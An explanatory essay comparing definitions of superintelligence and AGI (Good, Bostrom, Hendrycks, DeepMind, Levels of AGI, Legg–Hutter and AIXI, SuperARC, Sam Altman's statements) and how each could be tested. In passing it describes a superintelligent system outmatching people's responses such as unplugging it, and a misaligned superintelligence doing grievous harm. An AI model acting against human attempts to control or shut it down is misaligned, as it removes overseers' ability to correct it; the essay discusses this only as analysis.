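# Defining superintelligence: the competing criteria and how they could be tested

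## What a definition of superintelligence has to specify

Superintelligence usually means an AI system whose abilities clearly exceed those of humans, but people define it more precisely in different ways. Some mean a system that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. Others mean one that outperforms them at AI research, the work that produces better AI systems. Legislators have also begun to write their own definitions. Whether a system counts as superintelligent can therefore depend on which definition is used.

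### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician Irving John Good gave an influential early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of these activities, Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

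In that passage, Good defined his machine as better than people at everything, and inferred that it could design better machines because machine design is one of the things people do. The converse doesn't follow, since a machine could be better than everyone at machine design and still be bad at negotiating a contract. The inference also depends on the word "all". The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up Good's idea in 2014 under the name "superintelligence", and many definitions since then require superiority only in "virtually all" domains. AI research could be one of the exceptions, so these definitions don't imply that a superintelligence can design better machines.

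*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists "Recursive AI" and "Superintelligence" as separate kinds of system. Recursive AI can carry out the entire cycle of AI research and development without human input and produce markedly more advanced systems. Superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The paper adds that recursive AI could lead to superintelligence, which is a prediction that could prove false. Good reasoned in the other direction, deducing skill at machine design from general intellectual superiority.

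### AGI and how superintelligence differs from it

A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), refers to a system at about human level across most cognitive tasks. "Human level" also needs a definition. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists built from more than a century of human ability tests, and give each ability a tenth of the total score. In their 2025 results, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories, which shows how uneven a single system's abilities can be.

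*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, places AGI lower, at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as exceeding large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. ASI therefore involves a wider range of tasks, a stronger human comparison group, and clear superiority rather than rough parity.

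Being superhuman in one field doesn't make a system superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues rule out AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, although both are superhuman at what they do. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, since current models already are. A system can therefore be superhuman at many tasks and still be only an AGI, or not even that. They think a system at expert level, but no higher, across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. They treat intelligence as a continuum and see no need, for their purposes, to define exact thresholds.

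*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticizes the literature for often treating AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence as interchangeable. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) sorts definitions of AGI alone into three groups, based on learning efficiency, human-like breadth of ability and economic value. It attributes claims that AGI is already here to confusion over the definition.

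### Five things to fix

One remedy is an operational definition, under which a term applies if a specified result is observed. In 1950, Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. A simpler operational definition would count a machine as superhuman at chess if it beats the reigning world champion in a match. Anyone who accepts that definition can test whether a machine meets it.

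The rule is short because chess players settled most of the details long ago. Written out in full, it specifies five things that any testable definition of superintelligence must also specify.

| What to fix | Beating the world chess champion | "Smarter than humans" |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks (coverage) | Chess, under the standard rules | No list of tasks, and no share of them that the system must win |
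| Comparator | The reigning champion, alone at the board, without a computer | An average adult, a specialist, the best person alive or a whole organisation |
| Margin | More than half the points over an agreed number of games | Any lead at all, or a crushing one |
| Resources | Equal time on the clock, and an agreed limit on the machine's hardware or an explicit decision to have none | No terms for time, money or computing power on either side |
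| Judge | An arbiter whom both sides accept beforehand | Nobody in particular |

Changing any row can change the verdict on the same machine. If the champion can consult a strong chess program between moves, the machine faces a much harder opponent. A machine that would win on a rack of servers may lose on the processor of a cheap phone. If the match is shortened to one game, luck has more influence on the result.

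"Smarter than humans" leaves all five open, though "smarter" arguably implies some margin. Good's wording is more specific. "All the intellectual activities" defines the coverage, though nobody has a list of those activities. "Any man however clever" sets the comparator as the best individual at each activity. "Far" at least rules out a narrow win. The definition doesn't specify resources or judges.

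Genewein and colleagues go much further in specifying their own ASI. It must reliably outperform a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts have only the technology and learning available in 2010. Without a cut-off, the human standard would rise as technology improved, because people with better tools can do more. The cut-off also prevents the extreme case in which the experts build an ASI, let it solve the problem and claim the result as a human achievement. But nobody can assemble the group, so any verdict would rest on a guess about what it would have done, and Genewein and colleagues don't say who would make that guess. They also don't limit the computing power the ASI can use.

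*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tries to put numbers in the blanks. Its highest level, superintelligence, pits the system against vetted teams of experts on the same battery of tests, with the same infrastructure and price caps. The tests fall into families of related tasks, and for each family the margin is

$$m = \frac{q_A - q_H}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $q_A$ and $q_H$ are the average scores of the AI system and the experts, $n$ is the number of tasks in the family, and $s$ measures how much the gap between the two varies from task to task (its standard deviation). The system wins a family if $m$ reaches a set threshold, for example 2. Coverage is the share of families that it wins, and the superintelligence level calls for a win in every family tested. The system must also show sustained self-improvement, which joins Good's two ideas together again.

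This test handles resources much more carefully than most, but its margin depends on the number of tasks. Because $m$ grows with the square root of $n$, testers can raise it by adding tasks, even if the lead stays the same. Suppose a system leads the experts by one point on average, with a task-to-task standard deviation of ten points. On 100 tasks $m$ is 1 and the system fails, but on 400 tasks $m$ is 2 and it passes. The threshold measures how confident one can be that a lead exists, not how big it is, so a system could qualify without "far surpassing" anyone. Requiring a minimum lead as well as the statistical threshold would fix this.

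A more precise definition of superintelligence can move further from what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one "explication", and he judged the new concept by its similarity to the old one, its exactness, its fruitfulness for science and its simplicity. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies these criteria to definitions that have to cover both people and machines. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple but unrelated to what anybody means by the word. Beating the chess champion fails as a test of superintelligence for the same reason. Chen also warns that a word can change its meaning between people and machines. One can add memory to a computer but not to a person, so a contest in "memory" may compare two different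 things.

### Can a definition settle a public dispute?

Carnap thought that an explication is never strictly right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory for its purpose. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, picks one purpose, settling a public dispute about whether AGI has arrived, and scores definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- Operationalisability: whether the definition can become a test that a system could fail.
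- Generality: whether breadth is part of the definition from the start, so that nobody can choose a flattering set of tasks after seeing the results.
- Autonomy: whether the wording makes clear if a system must set its own goals or if good answers to prompts are enough.
- Reference class: whether the standard of comparison, such as the median adult or the domain expert, is precise enough to test.
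- Stability: whether the same rule keeps the same meaning over time.

Generality corresponds to coverage in the chess table, and the reference class corresponds to the comparator. The judge is treated separately in an unscored audit, which covers who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rule.

None of the definitions that Aguilera Briones scored rated high on all five criteria. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which is based on a well-educated adult, was among the best, rating high on operationalisability, generality and reference class. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", rated partial on every criterion. The popular definition of AGI as matching or exceeding humans on most cognitive tasks rated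 low on four of the five.

One claim is that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, that claim could hold only under the popular definition. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a well-educated adult as their standard, but they require systems to match that adult across the whole range of abilities, and the systems fell short on long-term memory. So two people can apply the same human standard to the same system and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they differ on how many abilities it must match.

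Aguilera Briones proposed the criteria, chose the definitions and scored them alone, and concedes that nobody has tested whether a second scorer would reach the same results. So the individual scores deserve less weight than the questions behind them, which apply to superintelligence with little change.

### What depends on the wording

Forecasts show most clearly why the exact definition matters. Aguilera Briones cites an expert survey, now some years old, with a median date of 2047 for unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The experts gave even odds of the full automation of labour only by 2116, 69 years later, although the two milestones sound almost alike. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong on any reading of his definition, but it will be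 harder to settle whether a forecast was right in closer cases.

Contracts and safety commitments raise the question of who decides whether a definition has been met. Under the partnership terms between OpenAI and Microsoft that dated from 2019, OpenAI reportedly had the power to decide that AGI had arrived, although it had a financial stake in the answer. In October 2025 the companies added an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration, and in April 2026 they agreed to payment terms that no longer depend on technological milestones. The safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic use narrower capability thresholds instead of the term AGI. On Aguilera Briones's reading, both companies still decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, though Anthropic has said it aims for independent external review.

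Different uses may need different definitions. Aguilera Briones notes that a threshold for triggering safety precautions can tolerate some false alarms, because it is meant to prompt action early. False alarms are not tolerable in a public verdict that affects money or legal rights. A ban on superintelligence has to bind developers before the system exists, but a match against the champion, or against ten thousand experts, can only test a finished system. Anyone drafting a ban therefore needs a warning sign that appears during development, as well as a definition of what is banned.

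## Better than humans in virtually every domain

Most people who warn about superintelligence or promise to build it mean a system that outperforms humans at nearly everything. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He listed three of those fields by name: social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he changed the definition to an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest".

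The two wordings differ slightly. The 1998 definition compares a superintelligence with the best human brains, while the 2014 definition compares it simply with humans. A later chapter of the 2014 book returns to the best current human minds, but requires superiority only across many very general domains. Bostrom described his 2014 definition as tentative, so it may be a mistake to read too much into these differences.

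Dropping the list of fields matters more. The 1998 wording excludes a system with no social skills, however good it is at the rest, whereas social skills could be one of the exceptions that "virtually" allows in the 2014 wording. Scientific creativity could be another. It presumably covers AI research, so the 1998 wording better supports Good's inference that such a machine could design better machines.

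Both versions leave open what the system is made of and whether it is conscious. In 1998 Bostrom mentioned a digital computer, a network of computers and cultured brain tissue as candidates. Leaving both questions open helps with testing, since an examiner only needs to look at what the system can do.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In the 2014 book, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His example is a brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a person's brain. Running at 10,000 times normal speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, because five hours would be like nearly six years for it.

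A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. An example would be a million AI engineers, each no better than a good human engineer, who coordinate well enough to design a new airliner in a week.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The difference is roughly like that between humans and chimpanzees, who wouldn't discover calculus even if they had a thousand years to think about it. Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998) already mentions a distinction between weak superintelligence, which is roughly a faster mind, and strong superintelligence, which is roughly a better one.

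In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence, although they can do things that no individual can. He argued that they aren't intellects and that they're much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 he accepted that an organisation could qualify in principle, but only if it far outperformed existing organisations.

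The form of a superintelligence affects which test would reveal it. If the humans have no time limit, a speed superintelligence may only match them, because people would eventually produce the same work, but a quality superintelligence would still outperform them.

### Why a chess program doesn't count

Bostrom excludes the chess program Deep Fritz because it is smart only at chess. He allows for "domain-specific" superintelligence, as long as the restriction is explicit. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, give the examples of Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level.

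Bostrom is mainly interested in what would bring about a superintelligence and what would follow from it, and the best argument for a broad definition concerns what would follow. People remain better than a superhuman chess program at everything other than chess, and they can use those other abilities to deal with it, for example by changing the rules of the game or unplugging the computer. If a system were also better than people at engineering, planning, persuasion and science, it would be better at whatever they tried in response. The broad definition marks the point at which people have no field left in which they are better, and a narrower definition can't do that without further argument.

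Breadth also matters because large projects combine several fields. Bringing a drug to market takes chemistry, statistics, negotiation with regulators and the management of many people, and being very bad at any one of these can make the project fail. A system with several superhuman skills may therefore achieve less than those skills suggest.

But the broad definition works poorly as a warning, because a system could do a lot of harm, or a lot of good, without outperforming people in enough fields to meet it. Erler and Müller think that domain-specific superintelligences alone could cause significant social disruption and threaten many occupations.

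### Three later versions

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems on performance and generality. The lowest performance level, Emerging, means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. The next three levels correspond to the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. For English writing, the comparison group would include only adults who are literate and fluent in English. Level 5, Superhuman, means outperforming 100% of humans, and a general system at that level is an artificial superintelligence. General systems must cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

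The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. Only a paragraph of context above the statement defines the term, describing systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

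In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what one will observe, and steering, which is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. A doctor predicts how a tumour will grow and steers by choosing a treatment. They define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every prediction and steering problem, except those where human performance leaves little room for improvement.

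| Version | Coverage | Comparator | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | "Practically every field", with three fields listed | The best human brains | Much smarter |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "Virtually all domains of interest" | Humans | Greatly exceeds them |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | Most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Every adult with the relevant skill | Any lead |
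| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | "Essentially all cognitive tasks" | All humans | Significant |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Almost every prediction and steering problem with room for improvement | Any human | Much more capable |

Morris and colleagues base the rating at every level on a system's minimum performance over most tasks, which is why the entry in the Level 5 row is "most". Under a literal reading of this rule, a system that narrowly beats every skilled adult on 60% of cognitive tasks would reach Level 5. That standard is probably weaker than they intend for a level they equate with superintelligence. Such a system would fail the other four definitions in the table because it beats humans on too few tasks and by too small a margin.

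"All humans" in the 2025 statement could mean each human individually or humanity working together, which would be much harder to outperform. Google DeepMind's 2026 definition avoids this ambiguity by using large groups of experts as the standard. Yudkowsky and Soares use "any human", which clearly refers to individuals.

Their exception for problems without room for improvement also keeps the definition possible to meet. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no machine can significantly outperform a careful child at the game, and no machine could meet a definition that demanded superiority at every task. The terms "essentially all" and "most" allow for such cases without identifying them.

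Yudkowsky and Soares's definition also covers steering. The "cognitive tasks" in the 2025 statement's definition could mean answering questions. A system that answered every question better than people but could not carry out a plan would then arguably meet the statement's definition and fall short of Yudkowsky and Soares's.

Shorter paraphrases tend to drop the range of domains first. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described superintelligence as AI "vastly more capable than humans", without mentioning tasks. AI laboratories can instead widen the range. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, a post for Microsoft's AI division, Suleyman (2025) describes AGI as matching human performance at all tasks and superintelligence as going far beyond that, without the qualifier "virtually".

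The Levels framework has drawn the most detailed criticism of the three. Aguilera Briones rates it high on generality, which the framework treats as a separate dimension, but only partial on its reference class, because the mapping from percentiles to levels needs more specification. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as binary, either narrow or general, and they propose five levels instead. This objection is serious for superintelligence because "virtually every domain" is a claim about degree.

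### Jagged ability and the counting of domains

All of these definitions require somebody to judge how broadly a system outperforms people. This is hard because AI systems improve unevenly. A system can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, a profile that researchers call jagged.

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the language models of the day Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, and rated them Emerging overall. They also warned that the order in which models acquire skills could matter for safety, since a system with strong knowledge of chemical engineering but weak ethical reasoning might be dangerous. *Characterizing model jaggedness supports safety and usability*, a 2026 technical report by Morris and others, examines such uneven abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026),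 by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match. The taxonomy would show where a system lags.

Performance can also be uneven within what looks like a single task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) concerns systems that answer one prompt correctly and then confidently give a wrong answer to a very similar one. A change in phrasing or formatting can cause the error, and a good average score hides the problem. The paper cites a 2023 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which using AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that appeared similar.

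Nobody fully understands what causes jagged competence. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) investigates this using an artificial task whose workings the experimenters knew completely. Each "board" of records yields five sums. The category of one sum, together with a mode carried over from earlier boards, sets the odds for the next board. A neural network that learned to predict the next board also learned the sums, but unevenly, and this unevenness explained some of its prediction errors. So a network can be good at a task while being unreliable at an underlying step. However, this is one small task, and the gaps in the sums didn't account for all the errors.

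Jaggedness makes it unclear how to count domains when defining superintelligence. Suppose there are ten domains with 100 tasks each, all equally important, and a system beats the best human on 90 tasks in every domain. It may well have the better average in all ten domains while losing on 100 of the 1,000 tasks. If those losses include something like noticing that a bridge design is unsafe, "virtually every" seems to overstate the system's ability. More failures appear as the domains are divided more finely, and none of the definitions in the table specifies how finely to divide them.

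It is also unclear whether workarounds should count. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a strength to cover a weakness, such as holding a huge amount of text in working memory because it can't form lasting memories. They warn that people may mistake this for genuine breadth. Bostrom's definition is more permissive because it is based on performance, so a system that beats people at a task by using a workaround still counts as better at that task.

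### The Legg–Hutter score

Any list of tasks meant to settle these questions is open to challenge. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and denies that "human-level" describes a property of general ability at all. It argues that human abilities vary with education, culture and tools, and suit the fairly narrow range of tasks that people's surroundings have presented. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar objection.

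In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that needs neither a list of tasks nor a human standard. It averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle run:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V(\mu,\pi)$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a maze, a card game or a market full of other agents.
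- $E$ is the set of all computable environments.
- $V(\mu,\pi)$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight in the average. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.
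- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting score.

A toy case with two agents and three environments shows how much depends on the weights. To keep the arithmetic easy, it uses much shorter programs than real environments need.

| Environment | Bits on machine 1 | Bits on machine 2 | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a repeating pattern | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
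| Finding a way through a maze | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Bargaining with another player | 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On machine 1 the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which gives

$$\Upsilon(A)=0.45+0.05+0.025=0.525,\qquad \Upsilon(B)=0.2+0.2+0.1=0.5.$$

Agent A comes out ahead. Machine 2 happens to have a short built-in command for bargaining, so bargaining becomes the simplest environment and the pattern the most complicated. The weights are now 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, and

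$$\Upsilon(A)=0.1125+0.05+0.1=0.2625,\qquad \Upsilon(B)=0.05+0.2+0.4=0.65.$$

The ranking reverses, and neither agent has changed.

In the first calculation, agent A wins although B does better in two of the three environments, because A's lead falls in the environment with the most weight. An agent can therefore have a higher Legg–Hutter score than its competitors without beating them in virtually every domain. The score makes breadth exact by using a weighted average instead of a count of domains, so a big lead in one place can offset losses elsewhere. The domains people care about most, such as medicine or politics, would presumably take very long programs to describe, so each would have a tiny weight. In the score's favour, an agent that does well across all the simple environments has to be able to learn a great variety of things, and that ability should carry over to complicated ones.

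### AIXI, the theoretical maximum

Hutter also described the agent that would get the highest possible score, and named it AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in. It gives each hypothesis $\mu$ an initial weight of $2^{-K(\mu)}$, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in, which shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted well. At every step it chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over the hypotheses by their current weights. It doesn't need a separate instruction to explore, because it tries something new whenever the information looks likely to increase later reward.

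AIXI is optimal on average but can lose to other agents in particular environments. Suppose an agent must choose once between two doors, with a prize behind one and no clue which. If the worlds with the prize on the left have more weight in the average, AIXI opens the left door. An agent that always opens the right door does worse on average, but it beats AIXI in every world where the prize is on the right.

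Genewein and colleagues add that AIXI should be compared with the method that produced a language model, because AIXI is a learning procedure that starts from nothing. Comparing it with the finished model would be fair only if AIXI got the same training data. They place AGI and ASI on a continuum that ends with AIXI, and treat any real superintelligence as an approximation that falls short of AIXI.

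### Objections to the score

Nobody can compute the Legg–Hutter score, because no program can find the shortest description of an arbitrary environment and the score averages over infinitely many environments. AIXI is incomputable for the same reasons. Computable approximations exist and improve with more computing power, but the power that brute-force versions need grows very rapidly with each steady gain in intelligence.

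The toy case illustrates the objection about the reference machine. Any universal computer can imitate any other by running an interpreter, so the choice of machine changes $K(\mu)$ by at most a constant, the interpreter's length. This matters little when an agent has plenty of data, because the evidence eventually outweighs the starting weights. But the score is a single sum whose weights are fixed, so no evidence can correct them. If the interpreter is 100 bits long, a weight can change by a factor of up to $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Jan Leike and Hutter himself concluded in 2015 that the Legg–Hutter measure is subjective, since a contrived reference machine can make almost any agent look brilliant or stupid.

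For a definition of superintelligence, though, I'd expect the missing human score to be the more basic trouble.

Defining superintelligence as scoring higher than people on this scale requires a human score to compare against. No such score exists, because nobody has tested a person on even a representative sample of computable environments.

Genewein and colleagues reply that they don't use the score literally, but value it because it gives "more intelligent" a definite meaning. Once someone fixes the reference machine, any two agents have a definite ranking, even if nobody can work it out. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which explains the limits of engines but not how to build one. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of current or future human interest, or give such tasks more weight. AIXI would lose many of its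 optimality guarantees under a strict restriction.

This reply successfully defends the idea that intelligence can go far beyond the human level, but it does little to defend a threshold. Genewein and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they concede that even if the score rises smoothly with computing power, the abilities of actual systems may stay uneven relative to people's. Weighting tasks by human interest also reopens the argument about which tasks belong on the list.

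### SuperARC

A group led by Hector Zenil of King's College London has turned the same body of theory into a runnable test, SuperARC, which it published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. In a 2026 interview with *Nautilus*, "Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots", Zenil defined a superintelligence as a system that is flawless at abstracting the key features of data and at making predictions wherever prediction is possible. Humans can't be superintelligent under this definition, because the system has to be both superhuman and flawless.

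The tasks cover model abstraction, inverse problems, and the prediction and generation of short sequences. Solving an inverse problem means finding the rule behind a given result. Someone who sees 1, 4, 9, 16 could store the four numbers or notice that they are consecutive squares. The rule is a compressed description of the data, and it can also be used to predict that 25 comes next. Zenil sees this kind of compression in the history of science, where astronomers began with long lists of planetary positions and ended with a few laws.

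The group tested leading language models, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek models, and found that newer versions performed worse than their predecessors. Zenil takes this as evidence that developers optimise their models for human-centred tests, which makes the models appear intelligent without improving their abstraction. In a preprint, the group also reported that its own hybrid method, which combines pattern recognition with symbolic computation, outperformed the language models on short binary sequences. This result is less surprising because the method comes from the same theory as the test.

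The interview appeared in June 2026, so the comparison can't cover models released since then, and findings about the direction of progress quickly go out of date. There is also contrary evidence from the same period. Nautilus reports that an amateur researcher, Liam Price, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that the model supplied the main logical breakthrough. Zenil responds that the systems now proving theorems are no longer pure language models, because developers have connected them to symbolic tools. He also admits that pure language models have gone further than he expected.

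SuperARC doesn't compare systems with humans, so it avoids the problem of the missing human score, but this makes the test narrower. Zenil says the group wasn't trying to test social intelligence, which Bostrom listed in 1998 as a requirement for superintelligence. A system could get every SuperARC item right and still be unable to negotiate a ceasefire. SuperARC also requires flawless performance, so a system that outclassed every human in every field would fail if it missed one predictable sequence.

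## Better than humans at AI research and at running an AI laboratory

Superintelligence can be defined without counting domains, by whether a system beats particular people at a particular job. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, defined it this way in August 2025, when the interviewer Cleo Abram asked him what superintelligence means and how anyone will know it has arrived. He described a system that does better AI research than the whole OpenAI research team, so that the company would use its processors best by letting the system decide which experiments to run (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). The same system would also run OpenAI better than he could. He added that it would be "better than other people at their jobs", and said all this would feel like superintelligence to him.

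Deciding which experiments to run is a large part of AI research, because researchers can think of far more experiments than their laboratory has the computing power to run. A system could write excellent code for other people's experiments and still choose badly among its own ideas for experiments.

The remark about other people's jobs makes the definition much broader. Altman didn't say whether he meant everybody or only his colleagues at OpenAI, who include lawyers and recruiters as well as researchers. If he meant everybody, the system must outperform people at nearly all paid work, and somebody has to decide how many jobs it may fail at. Without the remark, the definition covers only AI research and running an AI laboratory, and a system could meet it even if it were bad at other jobs, such as teaching.

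The comparison also shifts during the answer, from the whole research team to "the best researchers". A team that shares ideas and corrects its members' mistakes is harder to beat than any one of them. Altman asked only for "better", so a narrow lead would be enough, whereas Bostrom's superintelligence has to greatly outperform people.

Altman thought the systems of the day fell well short, calling them superhuman at one-minute tasks but a long way from thousand-hour ones. An OpenAI system had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have about an hour and a half per problem, and he guessed that a significant new theorem might take a top mathematician a thousand hours. The gap closed quickly in mathematics. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes a model resolving one open problem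 after another.

### Altman's other answers

Altman has answered the question differently on other occasions. In September 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted him telling the newspaper Die Welt that AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own" within a couple of years, and that this would start to feel like superintelligence. That criterion requires only discoveries, not the ability to run a company, but it is hard to apply because the fact that people haven't made a discovery doesn't prove that they never could.

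In a December 2025 podcast, Altman suggested that a superintelligent system would do a better job as president of the United States than any person could, even with AI's help, according to The Deep View's *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6*. OpenAI's April policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), likewise defines superintelligence as systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when AI assists them", as quoted by The Decoder. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a New Deal* (Goldman, 2026) leaves out the AI assistance, which makes the standard much easier to reach.

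| Date | What the system must do | Whom it must beat |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | AI research, running OpenAI, other people's jobs | OpenAI's research team, Altman, the people in those jobs |
| September 2025 | Make scientific discoveries | Humans working on their own |
| December 2025 | Serve as US president | Any person, even with AI's help |
| February 2026 | Run a major company, do research | Any executive, "our best scientists" |
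| April 2026 | Not specified | The smartest humans, even with AI's help |

The February 2026 entry comes from a speech at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*, quotes Altman as saying that superintelligence would "at some point on its development curve" run a major company better than any executive, including him. The Dailymotion transcript continues with "or doing better research than our best scientists". The management standard is higher than in August 2025 because it covers all chief executives instead of one. The research standard is probably lower, since the best scientists need not be working as a team, although "our" could mean either OpenAI's scientists or humanity's.

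Altman also said in New Delhi that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them. He added that OpenAI could be wrong.

It would be difficult to show that he was. A superintelligence would run a company better than any executive at "some point" in its development, so an early version could arrive on time and still be a poor chief executive. Intellectual capacity has no agreed unit either. A billion copies of a mediocre assistant might exceed humanity's total if their capacities are summed, but add nothing if capacity is measured by the hardest problem each side can solve.

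### From the 2018 charter to limits on superintelligence

OpenAI's 2018 charter is about AGI, which it ties to economically valuable work. OpenAI's 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, as quoted by TIME, called the first AGI "just a point along a continuum of intelligence" and warned that a misaligned superintelligent AGI, one whose goals conflict with what people want, could do grievous harm. The post placed superintelligence further along that continuum than AGI but did not specify where it begins.

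According to TIME, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained a very different definition of AGI, under which a system would qualify once it could generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to check than general ability, but it doesn't measure that ability. A company could earn that much from a narrow product with few competitors, and a brilliant system might earn little if its owner gave it away.

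In July 2024, Fortune (2024) described a five-level scale that OpenAI had reportedly drawn up to track its progress. Level 2 is human-level problem solving, Level 3 is agents that can take actions, Level 4 is AI that can aid in invention, and Level 5 is AI that can do the work of an organisation. The scale did not mention AGI or superintelligence, so Fortune asked where they belonged on it.

Altman's August 2025 answer resembles Level 5, but it requires a system to do better than one named organisation, whereas a system could do an organisation's work without matching the people there now. He had already changed OpenAI's stated aim in January 2025, when he wrote that the company was turning beyond AGI to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word" and that superintelligent tools could greatly speed up scientific discovery. The principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 gave AGI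 less weight than the charter had, according to Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026).

OpenAI's statements of November 2026 propose limits on superintelligence but do not offer a new definition of it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman wrote alongside it that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

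Such a limit needs a measure of how far AI is from people. OpenAI's best candidate is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which the company calls its closest approximation of model IQ. But OpenAI hasn't given a human score, so perplexity can be used to compare models with each other but not with people. The Legg–Hutter score also lacks a human score for comparison.

### The case for using a laboratory as the standard

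The best thing about Altman's August 2025 criterion is that the job and the people already exist. OpenAI's researchers routinely decide how to allocate computing power, and one can examine the results, whereas Google DeepMind's group of experts is hypothetical and has no past decisions to examine.

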